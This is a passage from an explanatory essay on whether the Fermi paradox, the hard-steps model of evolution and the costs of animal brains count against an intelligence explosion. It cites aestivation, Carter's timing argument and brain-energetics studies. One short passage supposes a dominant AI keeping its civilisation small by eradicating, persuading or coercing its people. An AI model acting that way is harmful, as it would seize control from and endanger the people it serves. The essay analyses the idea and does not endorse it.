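where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of backups elsewhere. Since c is tiny, almost any concern for survival justifies sending some. The inequality leaves out the danger that the probes might multiply out of control or turn into rivals. Ivliev's answer is to limit how often they copy themselves and to give them conditions for stopping. He expects these probes to be small, to hibernate for long periods and to avoid living planets, so that telescopes looking for the heat of enclosed galaxies would miss them.

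Ivliev does not conclude from this that the galaxy is full of AI we haven't noticed. He argues that it is implausible that every civilisation would refuse to expand, because a single old one could seed a large region. He also finds it implausible that they are all hiding, because every civilisation and every probe would have to stay below our detection limits and avoid using resources on a large scale. He therefore thinks it more likely that no old civilisation within reach of us ever crossed the threshold. This leaves open whether the obstacle was AI, politics, manufacturing or the rarity of intelligent life.

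We could test part of his proposal by searching the solar system for small artefacts. Astronomers have barely looked for them on the Moon, on the asteroids or in stable orbits. Finding one would show that quiet expansion happens, while finding none after thorough searches would make it less likely that such civilisations exist.

### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) offers a reason why many civilisations might make the same choice. Its aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, is that old civilisations expanded long ago, secured their resources, and are now staying inactive until the universe gets colder.

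The reason is the energy cost of computing. A computer can in principle do most of its work reversibly, without a minimum energy cost, but correcting errors requires it to erase information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T uses at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of erasures that a given amount of energy can pay for. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a minimum of around 10^−30 degrees. Energy saved until then could pay for about 10^30 times as much computation. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would be worth more than the whole observable universe burned today.

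In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that the aestivation hypothesis gets the physics wrong. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to erase information when the heat is released into the background radiation, but a civilisation today can put the heat elsewhere. Suppose it has a hot store of matter and a cold one. Heat flowing from the hot store to the cold one can power a machine that erases the computer's errors and moves the resulting disorder into the cold store. None of that disorder enters the background, so the background's temperature makes no difference. This can continue until the two stores reach the same temperature, and using them now does not reduce what the civilisation can gain from the colder universe later.

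Waiting is therefore worthwhile only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all such differences. Until then, it has good reason to take control of as much matter as possible rather than leave the sky untouched. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model of the background radiation is crude, and that a more realistic one could undermine both the hypothesis and their rebuttal. Even so, their objection removes the main reason for expecting AIs to be inactive now.

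Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković acknowledge that the hypothesis would fail if even one civilisation, or one group within a civilisation, behaved differently. They reply that sleepers would leave machines to guard their resources. These machines could stop younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes, and if the guarded territory were large enough, everything we can see might follow the same rules. The silence would then depend on one old civilisation instead of thousands of separate choices. This also implies that we live inside that civilisation's territory and that its machines have so far left us alone.

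### Could one cause keep every AI quiet?

The figure of 0.00004 depends on the assumption that each AI behaves independently of the others. That assumption would be false if guards enforced a rule, or if anything else affected every AI in the same way. For example, interstellar probes might be physically unworkable. Superintelligent AIs might also all find the same good reason to stay at home, though nobody has identified one that would persuade minds with different goals.

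Another possible common cause is that rapid growth always ends in collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that no civilisation can sustain exponential expansion, so those that survive grow slowly and have not filled the galaxy. But even a slowly expanding civilisation could cross the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed, so the limit on growth would have to be very strict and also apply to machines that need no farmland or breathable air.

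*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a forum post, argues that an AI powerful enough to dominate its civilisation could keep that civilisation small by eradicating, persuading or coercing its members. The post argues that persuasion is the least likely to work, because everyone would have to stay persuaded indefinitely. A dominant AI could prevent a breakaway faction from leaving, which answers Armstrong and Sandberg's point that expansion needs only one willing group. But the dominant AIs of different planets might still disagree with one another, unless one of them controlled the rest.

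A common cause that keeps every AI quiet can weaken the sceptic's argument only to the extent that it is believable. In the earlier example, with a 70% chance that no civilisation had arisen within range, the silence lowered a 50% belief that intelligence explosions are possible to 41%. If there is also a 10% chance of a common cause, the probability of silence when explosions are possible rises from 70% to 73%, and the belief falls from 50% to 42%. If the chance of a common cause is 50%, the belief falls to 46%. Such a cause would not necessarily make AI safer for its makers, because an AI that never leaves its planet can still kill everyone on it.

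## The late and single arrival of human intelligence on Earth

Every explanation for quiet AIs assumes that many species became clever enough to build one. Earth is the only place where anyone can study how often that happens. It has had life for most of its roughly 4.5 billion years, but only one species is known to have developed science and industry, and that species appeared within the last few hundred thousand years. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, debating the search for alien civilisations with the astronomer Carl Sagan, argued that intelligence must be very improbable because only one of roughly 50 billion species on Earth had evolved it. A sceptic about AI can add that what was hard for evolution will also be hard for engineers, so machine intelligence should be very difficult to build and an intelligence explosion harder still.

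Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft. He thought animal and human intelligence should give engineers the same confidence that intelligent machines are possible. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

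### Hard for evolution, easy for engineers

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats evolution's record as an upper bound on difficulty. If random mutation and selection can produce something, people who can plan and use theory should find it no harder to produce, and probably much easier. The sceptic's argument requires a lower bound, which evolution doesn't provide. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern societies.

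The upper bound is useful only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom show why by considering what it would take to rerun evolution on computers. They estimate that all the animals alive at any time have about 10^25 neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, within a single year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16. At the rate hardware was then improving, another century would add about 15 orders of magnitude, just enough to reach the bottom of the range.

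Engineers could avoid much of this work, because most natural selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that this could reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But if intelligence arises on only a tiny fraction of planets with life, rerunning the history of one planet would almost certainly fail to produce it. Engineers can also build AI without imitating evolution, but then Moravec and Chalmers could not cite evolution's success as evidence that the problem is manageable.

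### Why our own existence supports neither side

Every evolved civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if that happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom consider. The fact that we evolved therefore cannot show whether intelligence is easy or hard to produce, because we have not seen on how many other planets it failed to evolve. Moravec and Chalmers assume that our evolution shows intelligence is easy to produce.

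Echolocation, the natural sonar of bats and dolphins, is different because a civilisation could exist on a planet without it. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with civilisations, and both figures seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure. Evidence about intelligence can avoid the selection effect in the same way if it concerns something that observers did not need in order to exist.

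This reasoning uses SSA, with civilisations as the reference class. Under SIA, our existence is such strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily that the details of Earth's history hardly matter, although our late arrival is some evidence against its evolving very quickly everywhere.

### Clever animals outside the human line

We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their intelligence is evidence about how readily intelligence evolves that is not biased by our own existence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Relative to body size, they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight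 wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

Chimpanzees and gorillas are much weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily, as *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* explains. They share recent ancestors with humans, and an intelligent species will usually have intelligent close relatives, so their intelligence does not count as an independent success. The essay instead uses octopuses and dolphins, which are more distant from us. If the common ancestor of humans and dolphins was less intelligent than a modern octopus, then evolution can get from the level of a worm to that of an octopus, and from there to that of a dolphin, without much luck. This assumes that intelligence lies on something like a single scale, which is doubtful when comparing a solitary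 animal such as an octopus with a social one such as a dolphin.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, therefore makes it unlikely that complex learning and tool use were very hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. But all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, a worm. Human, octopus and insect eyes, for example, evolved separately, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which a common ancestor already had. The worm might likewise have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible and was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

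Animal intelligence might also fail to scale up. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that help little with other tasks. An octopus brain might work in a way that evolution could not easily extend to human-level intelligence.

Shulman concludes that there are three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the worm's nervous system may have been a rare design that was unusually easy to extend. Evidence from octopuses and crows cannot distinguish between them.

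### The argument from our late arrival

The date of our arrival is also still informative after accounting for the selection effect, because a civilisation could find itself on a much younger planet. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about half of the Sun's expected lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the time evolution usually needs to produce intelligent observers should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he expected it to be either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared early. Carter therefore concluded that it is much longer, and that observers exist only on the rare planets where they happen to evolve before time runs out.

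Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps, which are also the source of the tⁿ rule in the grabby aliens model. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a period T and that a hard step has a small constant chance λ of happening per billion years. The chance that it happens within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt. If n hard steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance of completing all of them by time t is approximately

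P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The division by n! is there because only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. Among planets that complete all the steps before time T, the share that have done so by time t is

P(t) / P(T) = (t/T)ⁿ.

All the λs cancel, so on planets where intelligence evolves, the timing depends on the number of hard steps but very little on their difficulty.

Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who must pick five locks by trial and error within an hour. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about the successes. In one typical success, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Nobody could tell from these times that one of the locks was a hundred times harder than another, or that only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open within about a quarter of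 an hour in the successful cases.

The formula limits the number of hard steps on Earth. If the planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion of them remain, we arrived when 80% of the time had passed. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or about 21%, of successful planets would have produced intelligence this early. The figure is 41% for four steps, 7% for twelve and about 1% for twenty. Hundreds of hard steps are practically impossible, but there is no sharp limit at seven. Carter first proposed only one or two, because he assumed Earth would stay habitable until the Sun ran out of fuel. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) after climate studies shortened the estimate of the time remaining.

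Sagan objected to Mayr that many routes to intelligence, each unlikely, could together make it likely. The timing result does not require a single route. Hanson reports in *New Hard Steps Results* that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to branching trees of possible paths.

### At most one hard step since the chimpanzees

On successful planets, the dates of the hard steps are spread at random over the available time. Suppose there were seven hard steps and human intelligence was the last. Each of the other six is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, which is 0.14% of that time, so the chance that any of the other six steps occurred since then is about 0.8%. Shulman extends the limit to the whole history of primates, but this is less secure, because primates are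 about 55 to 85 million years old and the same calculation gives roughly a one in ten chance of a second hard step in that time.

This result rules out a long series of lucky breakthroughs in the brains of our recent ancestors, but it does not limit how hard a single breakthrough could be, because the λs cancel. One step between apes and humans could still be so hard that it happens on only one planet in a trillion.

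Language is a leading candidate for the hard step in the evolution of human intelligence. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the genetic code and symbolic language were the two truly hard transitions. In each case, the code is useless without an interpreter, and the interpreter depends on the code, so both have to develop together. Linguists disagree about whether language arose suddenly or through gradual selection. But even if language was extremely hard to evolve, engineers do not have to repeat that process, because they can train machines on the language people already use.

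Some kinds of bad luck could also have no effect on when intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly always in a form that cannot support human-level intelligence. That form then occupies all the niches and prevents a better one from evolving. Very few planets would produce intelligence, but those that did would show no unusual delay.

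### Were the steps really improbable?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each one usually takes, whereas earlier work assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. They started by treating every order of magnitude between about five minutes and 10^19 years as equally likely for each step. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record and corrected for the fact that we could only have observed a success.

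The table gives the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence before it becomes uninhabitable. Eukaryotes are organisms with complex cells, including all animals and plants.

| Steps included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

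The dates are strong evidence that the steps do not usually happen quickly. But they cannot be used to distinguish a step that usually takes a trillion years from one that takes a million times as long, so any conclusion about extreme rarity comes mostly from the starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate that, in the three-step case, someone who ruled out expected times above 40 billion years would assign a 10% probability to intelligence having more than a 10% chance of arising in time. They consider this limit unreasonably strict, given how little anyone knows about how the steps happened.

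Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject the assumption that Earth was ready for humans from the start. Low oxygen is a plausible reason for a long delay, though Carter had written that it was hard to think of one. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less of it. Our arrival looks much less late when measured from the time when humans could first have breathed the air.

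Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. The ancestors of algae and plants absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium that became part of their cells, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* absorbed a different one in much the same way some 90–140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had arisen earlier and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

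The oxygen explanation is incomplete because the accumulation of oxygen may itself have required luck. Mills and colleagues think oxygen was bound to accumulate once photosynthesis produced it, but they accept that if it was not, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. They do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two steps could not begin until there was enough oxygen. This made fast steps more probable, but the probability that fewer than one planet in a trillion produces intelligence was still above 60%.

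*Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, an article by Mills's team in The Space Review, suggests that geologists could help settle the question by establishing when Earth first became suitable for each step, and biologists by looking for signs that some steps happened more than once. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a second independent origin of life or complex cells would show that the step was not extraordinarily rare, but that finding eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would not.

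This dispute matters less to arguments about AI than it seems. Our late arrival counts against AI only if much of the luck was needed for intelligence itself, and none of the dates establish that. If a shortage of oxygen delayed us, that wouldn't delay machines, and engineers don't need to repeat the origin of life or complex cells if the difficulty lay there.

### The first species blocks the next

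Humans might be the only technological species on Earth because the first such species prevents others from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom call this pre-emption. People have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, and all other hominids have disappeared. Anthropologists still debate whether humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If most technological species do the same, nearly all of them will have no intellectual equals on their planet, even where human-level intelligence evolves easily.

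We would expect to be the only species with human-level intelligence even if we had left other animals undisturbed, because the first species to reach that level will almost always ask whether it is alone long before a second one evolves. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. If another lineage independently reached human level once every 10 million years on average, the chance that one had done so since we appeared would be only about 2%.

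The sceptic can reply that, at this rate, intelligence should have appeared long before humans did. This is a good objection, but it repeats the argument from lateness, and the absence of a second intelligent species adds almost nothing to it.

### What an earlier industry would leave behind

Nobody can be sure that humans were the first intelligent species on Earth. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) ask whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that existed millions of years ago. Palaeontologists have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaurs from the whole age of dinosaurs, so a species that had existed for as short a time as ours might have left no known fossils. Cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface, and the oldest large area of exposed land is about 1.8 million years old. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would be unlikely to find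 fossils or objects from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) repeats this limit.

Chemical traces would last longer but be ambiguous. Our civilisation will probably appear in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimetres thick, with unusual carbon, signs of warming and more metals. About 56 million years ago, a rapid release of carbon, probably caused by volcanic activity, warmed the planet by 5–7°C and left a similar layer. Plastics, synthetic chemicals or plutonium from a nuclear war would be more distinctive, but another species might not have made any of them, and nobody knows how long plastics survive in sediment.

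Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that an earlier industrial civilisation existed, and there is no evidence of one. Their analysis still weakens the claim that technological intelligence has appeared only once. It does less to weaken the claim that Earth has had no earlier intelligence explosion, because a species that burned coal for 300 years and died out could easily escape notice, while a runaway AI that lasted and used the planet's resources would be hard to miss. However, humans would probably never have evolved if such an AI had existed, so observation selection also affects what we can infer from its absence.

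### From human level to beyond it

Even if human-level intelligence is extremely rare, its rarity is evidence about how many civilisations get the chance to build AI, not about what happens when one does. The unlikely step may have come early in evolution, such as in the nervous system of a worm 560 million years ago, and everything after that may have been comparatively easy. Shulman points out that developers might then get little warning between AI at the level of a mouse or chimpanzee and AI at human level.

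AI systems already do part of Anthropic's AI research with only high-level supervision. This is direct evidence of how hard machine intelligence is to build, and much better evidence than the date humans evolved.

Moravec's argument has a similar gap. Birds showed that flight was possible, and human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but no animal has shown that intelligence far beyond the human level is possible. Evolution has had only a few hundred thousand years to improve on *Homo sapiens*, which is too short to be a fair test. Earlier animals had hundreds of millions of years, and most lineages did not become steadily more intelligent, even though they already had brains to build on.

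## What brains cost, and why no other animal lineage kept getting smarter

No animal lineage is known to have reached human ability before humans did, despite hundreds of millions of years of competition. If more intelligence were always an advantage, a slightly cleverer fish would have left more young than its neighbours, and so would its cleverest descendants. Many lineages would have evolved ever larger brains, and some lineage would have reached human ability long before humans. A sceptic about AI can infer that additional intelligence brings low or falling returns, so a machine that keeps making itself smarter will soon gain little by it.

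More recently evolved lineages of backboned animals tend to have larger brains than the lineages they came from, according to *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022). *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) reports that the average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a cold-blooded vertebrate of the same body size. But amphibians and most fish stayed small-brained, and brains shrank in some bats and extinct island goats. To explain why brains stopped growing at such different sizes, the sceptic needs more than a general law of falling returns.

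### Is human intelligence the natural maximum?

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an article in the magazine Philosophy Now, Miles argues that natural intelligence has two limits. The first comes from group life. Clever animals are better at cheating each other, so their groups hold together only if they stay small. Baboon groups usually number up to about 200, and chimpanzee groups rarely exceed 100. Human ancestors got past this limit by developing language, which Miles considers a one-in-a-billion event, but they immediately reached the second. Shared culture now held groups together, so natural selection had nothing left to act on and stopped making people smarter. Miles concludes that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of around 100, however old their species.

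The first ceiling fits the evidence poorly. In primates, whales and dolphins, species with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, as Heldstab and colleagues report, although the pattern does not hold among the great apes. Group stability also cannot explain why octopuses, which are mostly solitary, did not become even smarter.

Culture does not end natural selection either. Selection continues as long as people differ in inherited ways that affect how many children they have, and Shulman and Bostrom cite genetic research suggesting that adaptive selection in humans has recently accelerated. If selection for intelligence did stop, evolution would no longer be raising intelligence, but engineers could still raise it in machines. Miles does not use the ceilings to dismiss AI. He fears that an AI built by imitating biology would probably miss the rare transition that made humans compassionate.

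### Selection stops where the costs catch up

Most biologists who study brain size explain its limits by cost. According to the expensive brain hypothesis, a larger brain can evolve only if the animal can supply it with energy constantly, either by taking in more or by spending less on something else. Selection then enlarges the brain while

additional offspring gained > additional offspring lost,

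and stops when the two are equal. The gains come from finding food, escaping predators or winning mates. The losses come from the energy and time that the brain takes from growth and reproduction.

Suppose that each doubling of an animal's brain brings in another 10 units of food a day, and that each unit of brain uses 1 unit of food a day. Doubling from size 1 to 2, then to 4, 8 and 16, takes an extra 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of food a day, so each doubling brings in more food than it needs. The next doubling would need an extra 16 units and bring in only 10, so the brain stays at size 16. If each unit of brain used a hundredth as much food, doubling would keep producing a net gain until the brain reached size 1,024.

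The sceptic is right that returns fall in both versions of this example, because each doubling takes more brain tissue than the one before but brings in the same amount of food. But growth stops at a different point in each version, and the final sizes differ by a factor of 64, because brain tissue requires more food in one than in the other. If a lineage's brain stopped growing, we can infer that the next increase was not worth the extra food to that animal. We can't infer how much ability the increase would have added, or whether it would have been worthwhile if brain tissue had required less food.

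The number of offspring an animal has is also a poor measure of its abilities. An antelope that could do algebra would be far more intelligent than other antelopes but would have no more calves. Greater intelligence could therefore add few offspring and still greatly improve the abilities that AI research needs.

### The energy a brain uses

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of its energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy at 3–4% for most mammals and about 8% for monkeys and apes.

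The brain's share of the body's energy is much higher in children. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues combined existing PET scans, which measure the brain's glucose uptake, with MRI scans, which measure its volume, to calculate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At birth, the brain's use was equivalent to 52.5% of the body's resting energy in boys and 59.8% in girls. It peaked in childhood at about 66% in boys and 65% in girls, or more than 40% of all the energy a child needs in a day. Older estimates had put the peak at birth. According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's.

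Children's bodies grew most slowly at the ages when their brains used the most energy, and growth sped up again as the brain's energy use declined. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as evidence that children grow slowly because their brains use the energy that growth would need. The timing matches closely, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other, since both could follow a shared developmental schedule.

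Brains also need a constant supply of energy. When an animal starves, its body can turn fat into fuel for the brain, but this covers only 60–70% of what the brain needs. Heldstab and colleagues describe a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains for their size than relatives that stay active. Migratory birds have smaller brains than birds that stay in one place, and the further they fly, the smaller their brains are. The review also reports small brains in Bornean orangutans, which go through long periods with little fruit.

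Even where food is plentiful, an animal has limited time to eat each day. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* starts from the finding that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Raw food provides few calories per hour of feeding, so a great ape can sustain a large body or many neurons, but not both. Human ancestors probably escaped this limit.

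### Did brains grow at the expense of guts?

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain how humans meet the energy needs of their large brains. Brain tissue needs over 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, according to *Brains and guts in human evolution*, yet humans' energy use at rest is not unusually high for their size. The human gut, which also needs a lot of energy, is smaller than expected for a primate of our weight. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that a better diet let the gut shrink, and that the energy this saved went to the larger brain.

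Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the expensive-tissue hypothesis on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. If the hypothesis held for mammals in general, species with large brains would have small guts. After correcting for fat-free body weight, they found no such relationship for the gut or any other expensive organ, but they did find that mammals with larger brains carry less fat. Fat needs little energy but is heavy to carry, so it seems that mammals either store energy for hard times or use their intelligence to find food. Humans are an exception, with both large brains and plenty of fat.

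The evidence from fish is more favourable to the hypothesis. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) found that cichlid species in Lake Tanganyika with larger brains have smaller guts and care more for their young. The evidence in humans is inconclusive. For *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition* (2024), Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry and estimated how investment in brain tissue affects muscle and other organs, leaving out the gut because it is hard to scan. The estimated effect was negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but the uncertainty ranged from a large negative effect to a modest positive one.

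Animals with large brains might instead have a faster metabolism. Heldstab and colleagues cite a positive correlation between brain size and resting energy use across mammals. But in Song and colleagues' analysis of birds and mammals, body temperature and the size of newborns explained brain size, and metabolic rate had no direct effect. Biologists agree that large brains need extra energy but not on how animals supply it, and the answer probably differs between lineages. The argument about AI depends only on the energy requirement.

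### Breeding animals to be cleverer

Breeding experiments can separate causes from effects more easily than comparisons between species can. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies, with three separate populations for each. After two generations, they tested females' learning by hanging a card with two symbols at one side of the tank and a card with four at the other, and putting food on only one side. When they later showed the cards without food, the large-brained females chose the correct side more often. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and in later work the large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks. By the fifth generation, the large- and small-brained fish differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of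 neurons.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the large-brained females were cleverer. They might have been hungrier, and so practised more, or paid more attention to visual symbols. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish ate during training, because it got no other food, and that the two groups were equally willing to eat when offered something new. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, then found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a test of 96 females from the same breeding lines in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict how they learned.

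These experiments count against the idea that guppies had reached a biological limit on brain size. The population already had inherited variation in brain size, and two generations of selection were enough to produce larger brains. Wild guppies' brains probably stay smaller because guppies with larger brains have fewer young. The experiments cannot show how much further selection could enlarge the brain, and a 15% larger guppy brain is still very far from a human one.

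Better learning has other drawbacks for fruit flies. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred flies that learned better and found that their larvae competed less well with others, whether or not the flies ever used their learning ability. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reported a trade-off with lifespan in both directions. Flies bred for better learning died sooner, and flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well on a smell test when young, though this difference disappeared with age.

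Other animals gave up less to become better learners. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on parasitic wasps that became fast learners within ten generations of selection. Their brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps, and measurements of lifespan, fat reserves and fertility showed only modest trade-offs.

After the guppy experiment, Aiello told National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the result to other animals and wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice. In *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) studied mice bred for high or low energy use at rest. The high-energy mice had bigger guts but not significantly bigger brains. They still learned faster to find sugar water and avoid bitter water, and the connections between their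 neurons strengthened more readily. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, a follow-up on the same mice, links their better learning to neurons that use more energy. The mice were bred for metabolism rather than brain size and had as much food as they wanted, so the experiment does not rule out a trade-off between brain and gut in the wild.

The evidence from wasps and mice also weakens the sceptic's reading of the fossil record. A skull shows how big a brain was but not how well it learned, so a lineage whose brains stayed the same size could still have become somewhat more intelligent.

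### Growing up slowly and dying young

A large brain also takes time to grow, and the animal needs time to learn how to use it. Heldstab and colleagues report that large-brained birds and mammals mature later and breed less often than their small-brained relatives. Infants of large-brained primates start learning skilled hand movements later than other primate infants. Until a young animal can feed itself, its brain uses a lot of energy and contributes almost nothing to getting food.

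How much this delay costs depends on how dangerous life is. Suppose an animal survives each year with probability s, matures at age a, and then has m young a year. It reaches maturity with probability s^a and can then expect 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s) breeding years, so the expected number of young over its life is

m × s^a / (1 − s).

If a fraction s of animals survives each year, delaying maturity by one year multiplies the average number of young an animal has in its lifetime by s. To make up for the delay, a larger brain must raise the number of young per year by a factor of 1/s. That is an increase of 11% if 90% of animals survive each year, and a doubling if only half do.

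A larger brain may also help an animal survive, but this does not always make up for maturing later. If it raises yearly survival from 50% to 60% and delays maturity from one year to two, the expected number of young still falls by 10%. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about deadly environments, where animals have little time to benefit from what they learn. Many small animals, such as mice, live in such environments because intelligence cannot protect them from every predator.

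Parents can supply some of the energy their young need to grow brains. Song and colleagues compared the brains and newborns of 2,580 vertebrate species. The size of the young and the size of adult brains evolved together in several groups whose parents guard, carry or nourish their eggs, but not where parents abandon them. This is because parents that provide such care can produce fewer and larger young, which start life with more of their brain already built. Sharks and rays, many of which feed their embryos, have brains about as large for their bodies as those of some birds.

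Warmth also matters, because when a cold-blooded animal cools down, its brain saves much less energy than the rest of its body and so takes a larger share of a smaller total. In a separate sample of 1,059 species, warmer bodies and larger newborns each went with larger brains, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of the two. Carel van Schaik, one of the three researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* that humans were lucky to be warm-blooded and to have large babies that adults feed for years.

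These conditions mean that high intelligence had fewer chances to evolve. Most of the billions of species that have ever lived were cold-blooded, short-lived or left their eggs untended. They are not independent trials of whether intelligence is an advantage, because the same few obstacles stopped nearly all of them.

### Natural selection is a poor search for intelligence

Even in a warm, long-lived species with devoted parents, natural selection looks for intelligence very inefficiently. Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons besides the costs of energy and time:

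- When selection for intelligence is weak, a useful improvement spreads slowly, which delays every later improvement that depends on it.
- A lineage can get stuck with a design that is better than all its close variants but much worse than a distant one. Every small change is harmful, so selection cannot reach the better design, whereas an engineer could notice the problem and start again.
- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and each one wastes an embryo.
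- When several mutations have similar effects, selection still has to test each of them separately, whereas a person could learn from the first few what to expect from the rest.

Engineers can also set a series of intelligence tests that get harder in small steps. Animals in nature face no such series, and one that can already get its usual food and deal with its usual enemies may gain nothing from being slightly smarter.

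An animal also cannot use its intelligence to improve its brain. A crow that invents a tool gets more food, but it cannot redesign its neurons or those of its chicks. Animal lineages therefore never had the feedback loop in Good's definition of an intelligence explosion, so strictly speaking none of them is a failed explosion. They are evidence only about how much greater intelligence increases an animal's number of offspring, given the biological demands of a larger brain.

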